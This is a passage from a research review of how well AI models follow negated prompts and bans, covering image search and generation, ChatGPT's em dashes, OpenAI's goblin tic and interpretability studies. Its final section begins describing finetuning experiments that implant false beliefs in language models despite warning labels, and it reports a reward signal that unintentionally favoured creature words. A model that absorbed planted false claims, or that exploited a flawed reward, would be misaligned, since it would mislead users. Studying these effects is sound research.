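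Later work suggests that CLIP does not lose the negation entirely. Sammani and colleagues took 4,000 captions, had a language model negate each one, and trained a simple classifier on the hidden states of CLIP's text encoder. It could tell the original captions from the negated ones at least 99% of the time. The classifier could have done this by detecting words like "no", without any information about what they exclude. But the researchers then shifted the hidden states of negated search queries in the direction that the classifier had found, and the share of searches with a correct top result rose from 44.9% to 54.3%. Some usable trace of the negation must therefore survive inside the encoder, even if the final vector barely reflects it.

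*SpaceVLM* (2025) argues, more pessimistically, that no amount of retraining will let a single vector represent a negation. The intuition is that pictures without a cat have almost nothing in common, so no single point can be close to all of them and far from every picture of a cat. This is a serious problem for image search, but less clearly one for generators, because Stable Diffusion receives a vector for each token in the prompt rather than one for the whole prompt.

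CLIP cannot be the only cause. Qwen-Image encodes its prompts with a full vision-language model instead of CLIP, yet in NegT2IBench its accuracy fell from 67.5% with one positive statement to 35.2% with one negated statement. Either its encoder also represents positive and negated statements too similarly, or the image-generating part has never learned to act on the difference. Training captions that seldom mention absences could cause both problems.

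The most direct test is to replace only the generator's text encoder, and the results conflict. Park and colleagues retrained CLIP's text encoder on captions with accurate negations and put it into Stable Diffusion 1.4. The share of pictures that showed the subject without the unwanted feature rose from 29.5% to 44.9%. When Elfatairy and colleagues put the retrained encoder into Stable Diffusion 1.5, overall accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%.

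Differences between the tests may explain some of this. Park and colleagues used prompts such as "a street with no lights", whereas NegT2IBench's prompts cover colours, materials and positions, and many contain several statements. Elfatairy and colleagues also ran the two encoders with different guidance settings. Another possible reason is that Park and colleagues relied on a poor judge.

### Errors by automated judges

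People can't check hundreds of thousands of pictures, so many studies use a vision-language model to judge whether each one complies. Park and colleagues used mPLUG. Elfatairy and colleagues compared mPLUG and seven other judges with the majority verdict of three annotators on 600 pictures. The annotators accepted 34.3% of the pictures, while mPLUG accepted 8.8%. Agreement between mPLUG and the annotators was 0.16, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Park and colleagues scored different pictures, but this result still makes the gain they reported hard to rely on.

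Better judges also mistakenly detect things that aren't in the image. InternVL3-8B rejected 42% of the negated statements that annotators considered satisfied, and Qwen3-VL-32B, the most accurate judge, rejected 19%. These errors make generators look worse than they are.

Putting the negation into the question can cause the opposite mistake. Qwen3-VL-8B caught 84% of violations when asked whether a bench was wooden, but only 36% when asked whether the bench was non-wooden. Negating the question should reverse a judge's answer, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer reversed only 41% of the time. *NegVQA* (2025) found significant weaknesses with negated questions across 20 vision-language models. As models grew, performance got worse before it improved.

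Both autumn benchmarks avoid this problem. T2I-NSI gives its recognition programs only positive descriptions, and NegT2IBench uses object detectors and measurements of colour, size, position and depth instead of questions. Its agreement with the annotators' majority was 0.72, higher than the 0.66 between a single annotator and the other two. However, the researchers tuned its thresholds on 140 labelled pictures, apparently from the same 600, which would slightly inflate the agreement. People find these judgments hard too. All three annotators agreed on 88% of positive statements but only 70% of negated ones.

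Tests of image search have a different weakness. NegBench accepts only one picture as the right answer to each query, although many pictures might fit a query for a clean kitchen with no person in it. Sammani and colleagues rescored CLIP's results, using Qwen3-VL-32B to judge first whether the top picture fitted the rest of the query, and then whether it left out the excluded object. The picture passed the first check 47.2% of the time and both checks 40.3% of the time. So when it passed the first check, the excluded object was absent in about 85% of cases, perhaps often because it was unlikely to be there anyway. Most of the failed searches failed the first check, which did not involve the negation.

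## Reports from deployed chatbots and coding agents

Most evidence from deployed products consists of complaints, company announcements and press coverage, so it is messier than benchmark results. Two cases at OpenAI are unusually well documented, and in both the ban targeted a stylistic habit the model already had.

### ChatGPT's em dashes

ChatGPT used em dashes so often that many readers came to see them as a sign of machine-written text, and it kept using them after users told it to stop. In *ChatGPT’s failure to follow persistent instruction relating to long em dashes*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user complained that when they selected a sentence and asked ChatGPT to remove or replace its em dash, the new sentence still had one. Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen* reports that the chatbot used to ignore instructions to avoid em dashes.

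On 14 November 2025, soon after the release of GPT-5.1, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman announced a fix for ChatGPT's habit of using em dashes when told not to. If users put the ban in their custom instructions, a settings box that ChatGPT takes into account in every conversation, it "finally does what it's supposed to do", Altman wrote in a post reproduced in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT finally fixes the em-dash habit, because punctuation matters*. In a second post, quoted in heise online's *Sam Altman*, OpenAI claimed only that ChatGPT was now "better at" leaving em dashes out. OpenAI also had ChatGPT write an apology for ruining the em dash, and Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* pointed out that the apology contained one.

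OpenAI did not explain where the habit came from, what it had changed, or how often the ban now worked. Gizmodo guessed that the company had given custom instructions more weight. Another possible explanation is that GPT-5.1 was better at following instructions in general, which was one of OpenAI's main claims about the model. The fix did not change ChatGPT's default style, and Digital Trends warned that a ban typed into an ordinary message might still fail.

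Later reports only partly support the announcement. Tom's Guide's *Goodbye em dash* mentions users who had set the instruction and still sometimes saw em dashes. Their reports show that the fix was incomplete, but not how often it failed, because people whose ChatGPT stops using em dashes have little reason to post about it. *Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?* (Drucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Claude still commonly used the mark as a connector in June 2026, but it describes their default style, not their response to a ban.

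In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026), an independent researcher, asked four models for 1,000-word essays on everyday topics and counted the em dashes. One version of the prompt said nothing about style. Another banned markdown, the markup that produces headings, bullet points and bold text. The last version kept that ban and added "Do not use em dashes." The table gives em dashes per 1,000 words.

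| Model | No restriction | Ban on markdown | Ban on markdown and em dashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.51 | 8.20 | 3.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.46 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.66 | 4.75 | 1.57 |

A ban can work and still look useless. With GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model older than the fix, adding an em dash ban to the markdown ban roughly halved the remaining em dashes. In a 500-word reply, the two bans together would cut the count from about six to about two. A user who saw those two would reasonably conclude that the model had ignored the instruction. This is under-suppression, with no sign that the ban made em dashes more common, since GPT-4.1 used fewer than it did under the unrestricted prompt, which never mentions them. Even with both bans, it used slightly more than the average of 3.23 that Freeburg found in eight published essays by people, though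 those essays ranged from 0.33 to 17.12.

The zero for GPT-5.4 fits Altman's announcement but only weakly supports it. The model used less than one em dash per 1,000 words without any ban, so there was almost nothing to suppress. Freeburg takes this low rate as a sign that OpenAI had trained the model to use fewer em dashes, which is plausible but unconfirmed. Freeburg also ran the models through the developer API, without ChatGPT's custom instructions, so the experiment doesn't test the fix Altman announced.

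A ban on markdown removed 98% of the em dashes from Claude's output, although it never mentioned them. An instruction can therefore sometimes suppress a habit without naming it. Freeburg argues that em dashes are a remnant of markdown, because models learn from web text full of dashes that separate items.

### The goblins

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models began putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors, according to the company's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, OpenAI checked it for verbal tics and found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI gave no starting rate, so both words may still have been rare. The company did not find the level especially alarming at the time.

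The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI could see where it was concentrated. One of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT was "Nerdy", whose system prompt asked for an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as any other response.

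The playful prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI had also trained its models to adopt the personality with reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rates a model's answers and training makes the higher-scoring kind more likely. OpenAI's researchers compared answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets they examined, the scoring system meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to rate the answers with those words higher.

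Goblins also spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt, where mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion as with it. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which the reward favoured some answers with goblins in them, the model produced more of these, and some of its answers became training examples for later models. The researchers found many such examples in the training data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The evidence that the reward was the original cause is good, but OpenAI hasn't published a test that trains the same model without that reward and counts the goblins.

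### The patch and the repair

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and creature mentions in one version of GPT-5.4 fell. OpenAI then addressed the cause by removing the reward that favoured goblins and filtering creature words out of the training data, which changes what later models learn.

The fix came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause of the goblin references. OpenAI employees noticed them immediately when they tried the model in Codex, the company's coding agent, so OpenAI added a ban to the agent's instructions. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* found the line in the prompt that OpenAI had published: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons". The line, which appears twice, also bans all other animals and creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's question.

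The ban in the Codex prompt takes effect at once and needs no training, but it leaves the model's tendency in place and applies only where that prompt is used. Gizmodo also described chat logs, posted by a Google employee, in which an agent used "goblin" several times in a day. That agent was built on GPT-5.5 with other software, so the ban did not apply to it.

OpenAI didn't publish figures for creature mentions before and after it added the ban to Codex. Its chart shows mentions falling in GPT-5.4, which OpenAI attributes to the end of the Nerdy personality, and rising again with GPT-5.5, but neither change isolates the effect of the ban. OpenAI also didn't report how often a model trained after the repair still mentioned goblins, so the public record doesn't show how well the ban or the repair worked, or which worked better.

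OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the goblin lines, for users who wanted the creatures back. Running the same coding tasks on the same model with and without those lines would be an easy way to make the missing comparison between forbidding the creatures and giving no instruction about them.

Even that test would not show whether a ban can introduce something the model would not otherwise have mentioned, which is the more worrying possibility. GPT-5.5 already talked about goblins and older versions of ChatGPT already used em dashes, so a ban on either had plenty to remove. A better test for priming would use the ban's last words, "other animals or creatures", which cover badgers and herons. OpenAI reported no habit of mentioning these animals, so counting mentions of them with and without the ban would show whether it had made them more common.

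### What developers advise

All three companies tell users to be wary of negative instructions. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, advises users to "Tell Claude what to do instead of what not to do". It recommends replacing "Do not use markdown in your response" with "Your response should be composed of smoothly flowing prose paragraphs." An OpenAI help page gives a milder version: "Instead of just saying what not to do, say what to do instead". The word "just" allows a prompt to keep the ban and add an alternative.

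Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* recommends putting negative constraints at the end of a complex request, because the model may drop them if they come too early. Google's *Prompt design strategies* adds that examples of what to do work better than examples of what to avoid. It contrasts a haiku that ends in a question, shown under an instruction not to end haikus that way, with one that ends in an assertion.

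The companies publish no data with this advice, only pairs of sample prompts, and they don't report how often each prompt succeeded. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* describes prompting as "a mix of art and science". The companies may well have tested the advice privately, but the sample pairs usually change more than the "not". For example, "smoothly flowing prose paragraphs" specifies what to write, whereas a ban on markdown only rules something out. Freeburg's first experiment, on twelve models, used both wordings in one prompt, asking for "flowing prose paragraphs only" and then forbidding markdown. Markdown disappeared almost completely, but only a controlled trial of rewording could show which half of the prompt was responsible.

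Some of the advice addresses a different problem, in which the model applies a ban too broadly. Google warns that "do not infer" can stop Gemini from doing basic arithmetic or combining facts from different parts of a document. It suggests asking for calculations and deductions from the text instead, followed by a narrower ban on outside information.

Anthropic ran into the same problem with Claude Code, its coding agent. The old system prompt told the model never to write comment blocks of more than one line. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) explains that this rule was wrong for users who preferred fuller documentation and for some very complex code. Anthropic replaced this rule with "Write code that reads like the surrounding code" and an instruction to match that code's density of comments. It cut more than 80% of the prompt for its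 newer models, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. But the cuts also removed examples, repetition and detailed guidance, so the test results are little evidence of whether positive wording works better than negative wording.

### Bans in the companies' own prompts

The same companies use bans freely. Just before one appearance of the goblin line, the Codex prompt forbids platitudes of the form "I will do X, not Y", which spells out the pattern to avoid. Google recommends a prompt that first makes the model a data extractor and then adds, "You are forbidden from clarifying, explaining, or expanding terms". Anthropic offers a sample prompt with "DO NOT use ordered lists" and "NEVER output a series of overly short bullet points" a few lines below its advice to avoid negative instructions. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* suggests a paragraph of such lines, starting with "Don't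 add features, refactor, or introduce abstractions beyond what the task requires".

The companies may have good reasons to use bans despite their own advice. Some bans have no good positive version. "Use plain metaphors" would remove much else from the style along with the goblins, while the ban removes only the creatures. Many of the bans also come with an alternative, as OpenAI's rule recommends. Anthropic's sample prompt about lists, for example, tells the model to work the items into its sentences. In one case, Anthropic suggests keeping the ban "NEVER use ellipses" but explaining that a speech program will read the text aloud and won't be able to pronounce them.

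A ban in a commercial prompt shows that its developers thought it worth including, but not that it works. They may also keep a ban long after the model has stopped needing it, as Anthropic's cuts to Claude Code suggest. In one sample prompt, a ban may only have led the model to replace some common fonts with others. The prompt tells Claude to avoid overused fonts such as Inter and Arial when designing web pages, then adds that the model still tends to settle on other common choices, such as Space Grotesk.

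Anthropic doesn't rely on wording alone to prevent expensive failures. Its recommended text for agents that handle money includes an instruction never to send a payment, but Anthropic warns developers that this "guides Claude and doesn't enforce anything". For an agent that must never pay, it advises developers to provide a tool for requesting payments and none that can move money.

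## Measurements inside language models

A forbidden word in the output looks the same whether the ban had no effect, had too weak an effect, or made the word more likely by naming it. Hidden states can help to tell these cases apart. A language model passes every token through a stack of layers, each of which adds to that token's hidden state, and the state after the last layer determines the logits for the next token. Researchers who have a model's weights can read these states, change them, and see how the changes affect the forbidden word's probability.

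### Semantic pressure

Rana's study of Qwen is the most detailed of these experiments. Its questions come in five groups of 500: unfinished idioms such as "Spill the ___", facts, common sense, short descriptions with an obvious missing word, and surreal sentences. Rana kept a question only if a separate language model answered it with the intended word without having been shown that word. Qwen then received each question twice, once with only the instruction to answer in exactly one English word, and once with an added ban on the intended word.

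Rana calls the target's probability without the ban its semantic pressure, written P0:

P0 = sum, over all spellings of the target, of P(spelling) × P(the word ends there)

The spellings differ in capitalization and in whether they begin with a space. The word must end where the spelling does, so "Paris" counts but "Parisian" does not. A P0 of 0.9 means that Qwen would answer with the target about nine times in ten if the word were not forbidden.

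Qwen answered each question 16 times under the ban, for a total of 40,000 answers, and Rana fitted a curve to them:

P(answer breaks the ban) = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P0), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. For a word with a P0 of 0.5, the sum in brackets is −1.57 and the result is 0.17, so the ban cuts the word's probability from 50% to 17%. With the ban, the curve runs from 5% for a word that Qwen would never have used to 45% for one that it would always have used. The curve implies that a ban backfires if the word's probability without it is below about 6%. That threshold is too precise for a smooth curve, but it fits the finding that bans on unlikely words did no good on average.

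| P0 | Questions | Answers that broke the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 and above | 903 | 43.9% |

The measured rates rise less evenly than the curve, with more than half of the increase in the last step and almost none between 0.4 and 0.8. Pressure also predicts averages much better than it predicts single questions. On the 903 questions in the bottom row, Qwen's most probable answer under the ban contained the target 438 times and avoided it 465 times. The target had been about equally likely in both groups, so something else must separate them.

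### The last six layers

Rana used the logit lens to find where the two groups begin to differ. This method converts the hidden state after an intermediate layer into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last one. Qwen has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Up to layer 21, the target's probability was near zero in every condition. Without the ban, it then rose to 0.94 in the questions that later failed and 0.93 in those that later succeeded.

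With the ban, the probability of the target's first token rose almost as high in the failures, to 0.86. In the successes, it peaked at around layer 25 and then fell to 0.22. That figure understates how well the ban worked, because the lens measures only the first token, which other words may share. The ban lowered the probability of the whole word by an average of 0.90 in these successes and 0.19 in the failures.

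Each layer has two parts that could be responsible. Attention copies information from other tokens, such as the words of the ban, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's hidden state separately. Rana calculated that in layer 27, attention lowered the target's logit by 1.2 in successes and 0.8 in failures, while the feed-forward network raised it by 9.7 and 12.4. The feed-forward network's contribution therefore differed more between the two groups. Without the ban, the groups looked nearly identical.

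Some difference had to appear, though, because these contributions add up to the target's final logit and Rana defined a failure as a question where the target ranked first. The useful finding is that the difference appears so late and mostly in one kind of component.

Activation patching tests for causes by copying a hidden state from one run of the model into another. Rana ran each of 250 questions with and without the ban, then repeated the run with the ban, this time replacing the hidden state at the final position in one layer with the one from the run without the ban. If the target's probability rises after this swap, the state from the run with the ban was lowering it.

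Swaps in layers 0 to 17 changed the probability by less than 0.01. At that depth, the hidden state at the final position doesn't yet carry the ban's effect, and later layers can still copy information about the ban from earlier tokens. In the successes, swaps raised the target's probability by at most 0.07 up to layer 25, then by 0.24 at layer 26 and 0.38 at layer 27. Nothing follows layer 27 except the conversion into logits, so a swap there restores the answer that Qwen gives without a ban. The smaller effects in earlier layers are more informative, because they show that most of the suppression happens in the last two layers.

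In the failures, the swaps lowered the target's probability, by up to 0.15 at layer 24. The ban had apparently raised it, which Rana takes as a sign of priming. But these failures are not typical, because Rana drew equal numbers from each band of P0. Questions with a P0 of at least 0.8 make up 20% of the patched failures, compared with 70% of all failures. Bans on those very likely words usually lowered the target's probability slightly, even when they failed.

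### Why the attention evidence for priming fell

If naming a forbidden word primes the model to produce it, the model might be giving more attention to that word than to "Do not". This can be measured, because each layer assigns weights that determine how much information it takes from each earlier token. In 90% of failures, the forbidden word received more weight than "Do not".

The same was true in 93% of the successes, so it cannot explain why some bans fail. The average attention weights also barely differed between failures and successes. For the most likely targets, the forbidden word received 0.011 of the attention in failures and 0.012 in successes, and "Do not" received 0.006 in both.

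The first version of Rana's paper sorted failures into types without measuring how often the same signs appeared in successes. Its code also had several errors. It summed the probabilities of overlapping spellings of the target and capped the total at 1, applied normalisation twice in the last layer of the logit lens, let earlier patching tests alter the stored state that later ones used, and omitted Qwen's chat formatting from the questions. Rana corrected the code and reran every experiment, so the older figures are no longer valid.

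One remaining sign of priming is that the ban raised the target's probability about twice as often in failures as in successes. Part of this gap follows from the definition of failure, which requires the target to end up likely. Some of the smaller rises are probably numerical noise, since running the same question in a different batch typically changed a probability by 0.003 and occasionally by much more.

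Priming is therefore a reasonable explanation for a minority of Qwen's failures, mainly those involving words it was unlikely to generate. In the rest, the ban either lowered the target's probability too little or hardly changed it. This last group, in which the probability fell by no more than 0.1, makes up a third of all failures.

### A recent mention that fades

Mann and colleagues make a much stronger claim for priming. They conclude that language models become more likely to produce a word after an instruction not to mention it. Their dataset, ReboundBench, has about 5,000 prompts built from a template. Each prompt gives a topic, bans a word and then adds distracting text. For example, a prompt about farm animals bans "sheep" and continues with a related sentence about cows and pigs. In other prompts, the distracting text is repetitive, or grammatical but nearly empty of content.

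They tested nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B, and scored what they call rebound like this:

rebound = log₂ P(target after this much text) − average log₂ P(target after the longest texts)

The score is measured in bits, and each bit represents a doubling of the target's likelihood. With related text, the score for Llama 3 8B peaked at about 13 bits, meaning the target was roughly 8,000 times as likely at the peak as after the longest texts.

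Both terms in this subtraction include the same ban, so the score measures how the ban's effect fades with distance. Niu and colleagues found that merely naming a word can also make it more probable, and that effect would fade too. Even if "do not" had no effect on the model, the probability of "sheep" would therefore be high just after the ban and lower later, and the score would indicate a rebound.

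Several details fit this simpler explanation. The effect appears in models such as GPT-2 Small, which was not trained to follow instructions and so was unlikely to treat the ban as one. The effect also fades quickly. With one exception, in GPT-OSS-20B, the score had dropped to half its peak within the first quarter of the range of text lengths. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that rebound intensifies with longer distractions. Related text had the strongest effect overall, which would be expected even without a ban, because sentences about cows and pigs make "sheep" a likely word.

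The paper's other score, which uses the matched prompt without a ban, deals with part of the problem:

suppression score = average of [log P(target, neutral prompt) − log P(target, prompt with ban)]

A negative value would show that the ban made the target more likely than it was without one. However, the paper's rebound tables use only the score based on the longest texts. Leaving out the ban also removes the target's name, so even a clearly negative value would not show whether the increase came from forbidding the word or merely from naming it. A prompt that mentioned sheep without banning them would distinguish the two, but the design doesn't include one.

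GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no rebound, and in some cases the reverse. Mann and colleagues suggest its training on synthetic data may be the reason. It is also one of the few models in the set with extensive instruction-following training, and it obeyed most bans in the Taboo experiment, especially when it could reason first.

To look for a mechanism, Mann and colleagues disabled attention heads in Llama 3 8B one at a time. Heads are the parallel units that make up a layer's attention mechanism, and this model has just over 1,000 of them. Disabling a head made almost no difference in 44% of cases. Another 27% of the heads had been raising the forbidden word's probability, and 30% had been lowering it. Most of the total effect came from 15 to 20 heads, with the strongest suppressors at around layers 8 to 13 and the strongest amplifiers at layers 12 to 17. Mann and colleagues describe this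 as early suppression that the middle layers partly undo.

The heads do have these effects, but the effects alone don't show that the heads are part of a rebound mechanism. A head that copies recent words forward would raise the probability of "sheep" in any prompt that contains the word, including one that asks for sheep. Researchers would need to show that the head behaves differently when the prompt forbids the word. Mann and colleagues repeat the main claims in the abstract of a later conference version, including that amplifying heads overpower the early suppression.

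The findings about Llama's middle layers and Qwen's last layers may be compatible. Disabling a head shows its effect on everything that follows, whereas the logit lens shows when a word becomes readable as a possible answer. A head at layer 15 could influence a competition between possible answers that the logit lens detects only ten layers later.

### What probes recover

Ramnauth and Scassellati asked whether a concept is still detectable inside a model that is obeying a ban on it. Besides the absent, mentioned and forbidden conditions, they used one that bans the target by description, as in "Do not mention or allude to a large white mammal living in arctic regions," and one that bans something unrelated, such as flowers. They applied all five conditions to 136 prompts covering 17 concepts, from white bears and knives to fraud and self-harm.

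They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take hidden states as input. For each concept and layer, they trained a probe to tell sentences that express the concept from similar sentences that don't. The probe scores each new hidden state between 0 and 1, and a high score means the state resembles those from sentences that express the concept. The table shows average scores across all layers of three small models.

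| Model | Target absent | Target forbidden by description | Target mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.138 | 0.553 | 0.772 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.088 | 0.459 | 0.550 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.131 | 0.537 | 0.708 |

The order is the same in all three models, and the probes can't be responding to the target's name alone, because this version of the ban never uses it. They may still be responding to the prompt rather than to anything the model does with it. Ramnauth and Scassellati averaged the hidden states over all the tokens to get these scores, and a description of a polar bear expresses that concept even when "not" comes before it. With bans that named the target, the gap between the forbidden and absent conditions was widest at layer 1, before the model had done much processing.

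Reading only the last token avoids some of this problem and gives a different result. The probes' scores under the ban rose sharply in layers 1 to 4 and then fell, while the scores for prompts that asked for the target stayed high through the middle and later layers. This fits a model that represents the target and then reduces its influence near the point where it produces the next word.

At layer 3, the last token scored higher under the ban on the target (0.667) than under the request to include it (0.366), which resembles a white bear effect. The wording may explain this, because the ban ends "Do not mention white bear" and the request ends "Include white bear in the description", so the last token comes right after the target's name only in the ban. The request scored no higher than the prompt without the target (0.389), which also suggests that the probe was responding to the nearest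 words.

The attention results are similarly mixed. On average, the model gave the target's name slightly less attention when the prompt banned it than when the prompt asked for it. Some heads did the opposite, most strongly one in layer 14. Average attention to the target did not differ reliably between prompts that banned it and prompts that banned something unrelated, but that comparison used only seven cases.

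Ramnauth and Scassellati also looked for effects on the output, where the evidence is weakest. Prompts that banned the target showed slight leakage compared with prompts that never mentioned it. The effect size was d = 0.23, meaning that the average difference was 0.23 times the standard deviation of the differences. That is small by the usual convention, and asking for the target produced an effect of about 1.0. Compared with a ban on something unrelated, the effect was about the same size but had the opposite sign (d = −0.26), so neither comparison is strong evidence of leakage.

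Despite the title of their paper, *The Attentional White Bear Effect*, Ramnauth and Scassellati say in their discussion that the models don't show the full effect. In the strong form they consider, a banned concept would have to be more detectable than a requested one, and in general it wasn't. They also leave open whether the remaining trace of the banned concept helps the model follow the ban or merely accompanies it.

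### Instructions not to think of something

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested a ban on what a model represents internally, rather than the usual ban on what it writes. Lindsey told nine versions of Anthropic's Claude, up to Opus 4.1, to write a given sentence while either thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or not thinking about it. Because the prompt fixed the sentence, any difference between the two instructions had to show up inside the model.

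Lindsey first built a concept vector for each word by recording the hidden state after a prompt such as "Tell me about aquariums" and subtracting the average hidden state for other words. Lindsey then measured how closely the hidden states pointed in that direction as the model copied the sentence. The match was stronger under "think about" than under "don't think about" in every model, but in most models it was above the baseline even under "don't think about".

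The baseline is the match with vectors for unrelated words. These words don't appear in the prompt, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of forbidding aquariums from that of naming them. Lindsey did test whether the word "don't" was enough to lower the match. The match differed much less, or not at all, between the remarks "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums", which suggests that the models were responding to the instruction and not just to a nearby negative word.

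In Opus 4.1, the trace of the word faded to the baseline by the last layer, while in the older Claude 3 models it was still present at that layer. A newer model can apparently represent a concept in its middle layers without carrying it through to the output. This gives less reason to worry that a persistent trace causes models to break bans, at least in a task where the sentence to be written has no place for the word.

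A replication on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, added the missing condition, a prompt that never names the word. It used 50 words and 50 sentences, and confirmed that "think about" strengthens the internal trace. But "don't think about" barely differed from never naming the word, and the gap was at least ten times smaller than for "think about". A different method, which translates a hidden state into an English description, gave the same result. A language model rated how clearly each description referred to the word, from 0 to 100. The averages were 54.4 for "think about", 1.2 for "don't think about" and 0.04 when the prompt never named the word.

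The replication's main results use a different way of building concept vectors, because the original method worked poorly on Gemma. The replication also dropped the runs in which Gemma failed to copy the sentence exactly. This removed 712 of the 2,500 runs with "think about", mostly because Gemma added the word to the sentence, and only 4 runs with "don't think about". In those four, the sentence contained the forbidden word, and Gemma rewrote the sentence to avoid it. For example, "Fresh bread was baking in the oven" became "Warm material was progressing within the heated compartment."

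### Forbidding compared with naming

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a later study of Claude, includes the comparison that the other experiments lack. It uses a refinement of the logit lens called the Jacobian lens. For each word in the vocabulary, the lens finds the pattern in a layer's hidden state that makes the model more likely to produce that word, immediately or later, on average across many ordinary texts. A word counts as present when its pattern is strong, even if the model never writes the word.

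The lens recovers readable concepts from some layers where the logit lens returns mostly noise. Qwen's forbidden words may therefore have been present before layer 22 in a form Rana's instrument could not detect. Even if they were, the last layers would still differ between failures and successes.

As in Lindsey's experiment, three versions of Claude 4.5 copied an unrelated sentence under various instructions about a concept or a sum. The researchers tested each type of instruction in several wordings:

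| Type of instruction | Example or description |
|---|---|
| Focus | "concentrate on X while you write" |
| Mention | Names X with no instruction attached |
| Don't think | "whatever you do, do not think about X" |
| Ignore | "X is irrelevant to this task" |

The lens almost never detected the concept when the prompt didn't name it. When the prompt named it without any instruction, it appeared in most trials, and telling Claude to focus on it raised that rate only slightly. Telling Claude not to think about the concept left it present about as often as just naming it. Calling it irrelevant made it appear much less often than that in every model.

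This is the clearest evidence on priming in any of these studies, and it supports a modest version of the idea. Naming a concept brings it into the model's processing, but forbidding it doesn't increase its presence further. The result for "irrelevant" shows that Claude can reduce the concept's presence, depending on the wording. A third task, silently counting characters, didn't follow this pattern, possibly because it was harder and its instructions were less clear.

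Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the study for general readers, compares the result to what happens when people try not to think of a white bear. It accurately reports that a forbidden thought was less present than a requested one but much more present than one nobody had mentioned. However, it omits the case where the thought was merely mentioned, so a reader could easily conclude that the prohibition itself had brought the thought to mind.

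In a further experiment with 40 concepts, the model was told not to think of a concept, and the lens found that concept in nearly every trial. It also found words beginning with "fail" in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%. Before the model was trained as an assistant, the figures were 17% and 30%. Neither appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. Anthropic suggests in its summary that Claude recognises its own lapse. The full study calls this interpretation speculative, because the experiment doesn't show that the failure causes the words to appear. An instruction to suppress a thought might bring up words about failing even when the attempt succeeds, and almost every attempt failed by this measure, so there were hardly any successes to compare.

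### Whether the trace helps or hinders

All of these experiments find some trace of the banned target in the model's hidden states, though in Gemma 3 it was close to nothing. Probes, concept vectors and lens readings cannot show on their own whether that trace makes the ban fail, because they detect information but not whether or how the model uses it.

The Claude study offers a little evidence that the trace of a forbidden word can help a model avoid it. In one example task, Claude needed the patterns that the Jacobian lens identifies in earlier layers to avoid mentioning a concept, but not to name it. Naming it required the patterns in later layers. If this holds more widely, erasing every early trace of a forbidden word would make a model worse at avoiding it. The finding would also fit Qwen's successes, where the target's probability first rose and then fell in the last few layers.

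Of these studies, only Rana's links the internal measurements to which bans the model broke, and it tested one small model giving one-word answers to questions with an obvious answer. In a longer reply, a model has many chances to use the forbidden word but also many ways to avoid it. Claude and Gemma 3 are larger, but the copying task gave them almost no opportunity to break a ban in writing. Mann and colleagues measured probabilities for single-token targets without letting the models write anything.

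The case that priming is the usual reason bans fail is therefore weak. Naming a word makes it more available inside some models, and this may be the main danger for a word the model would hardly ever have used. When the forbidden word is the obvious answer, the Qwen results suggest that the last few layers suppress it too weakly. Leaving the word out of the prompt would not make it a less obvious answer.

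## Experiments on learning from negated text

A ban in a prompt leaves the model's weights as they were, but negated text in training data changes them, so its effects outlast any one conversation. Finetuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of texts, changes the weights in whatever direction reduces this quantity:

loss = −(sum over all tokens of log P(token given the tokens before it))

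Finetuning lowers the loss by raising the probability the model gives to the tokens that come next in the training text. If a document starts with "The following story is false" and then reports that a singer won an Olympic race, finetuning makes the model better at predicting both the warning and the story. The loss doesn't measure how the model will later answer a question about the race without the warning.

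### False stories with warnings attached

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, encountered this problem while implanting false facts in models. They tried starting each document with a notice that it had been "inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false". The notice reduced belief in egregious falsehoods but had little or no effect on belief in plausible ones.

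Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, used much heavier warnings. They invented six claims, including that Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python programming. For each claim, they generated varied documents that treated it as true. They then added several sentences before and after each document warning that the content was false and that nobody should believe it.

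They finetuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model, on each claim. They then asked it 50 questions about the claim, including some designed to detect whether the model was only repeating the documents.

| What the model received | Average belief in the claims |
|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5% |
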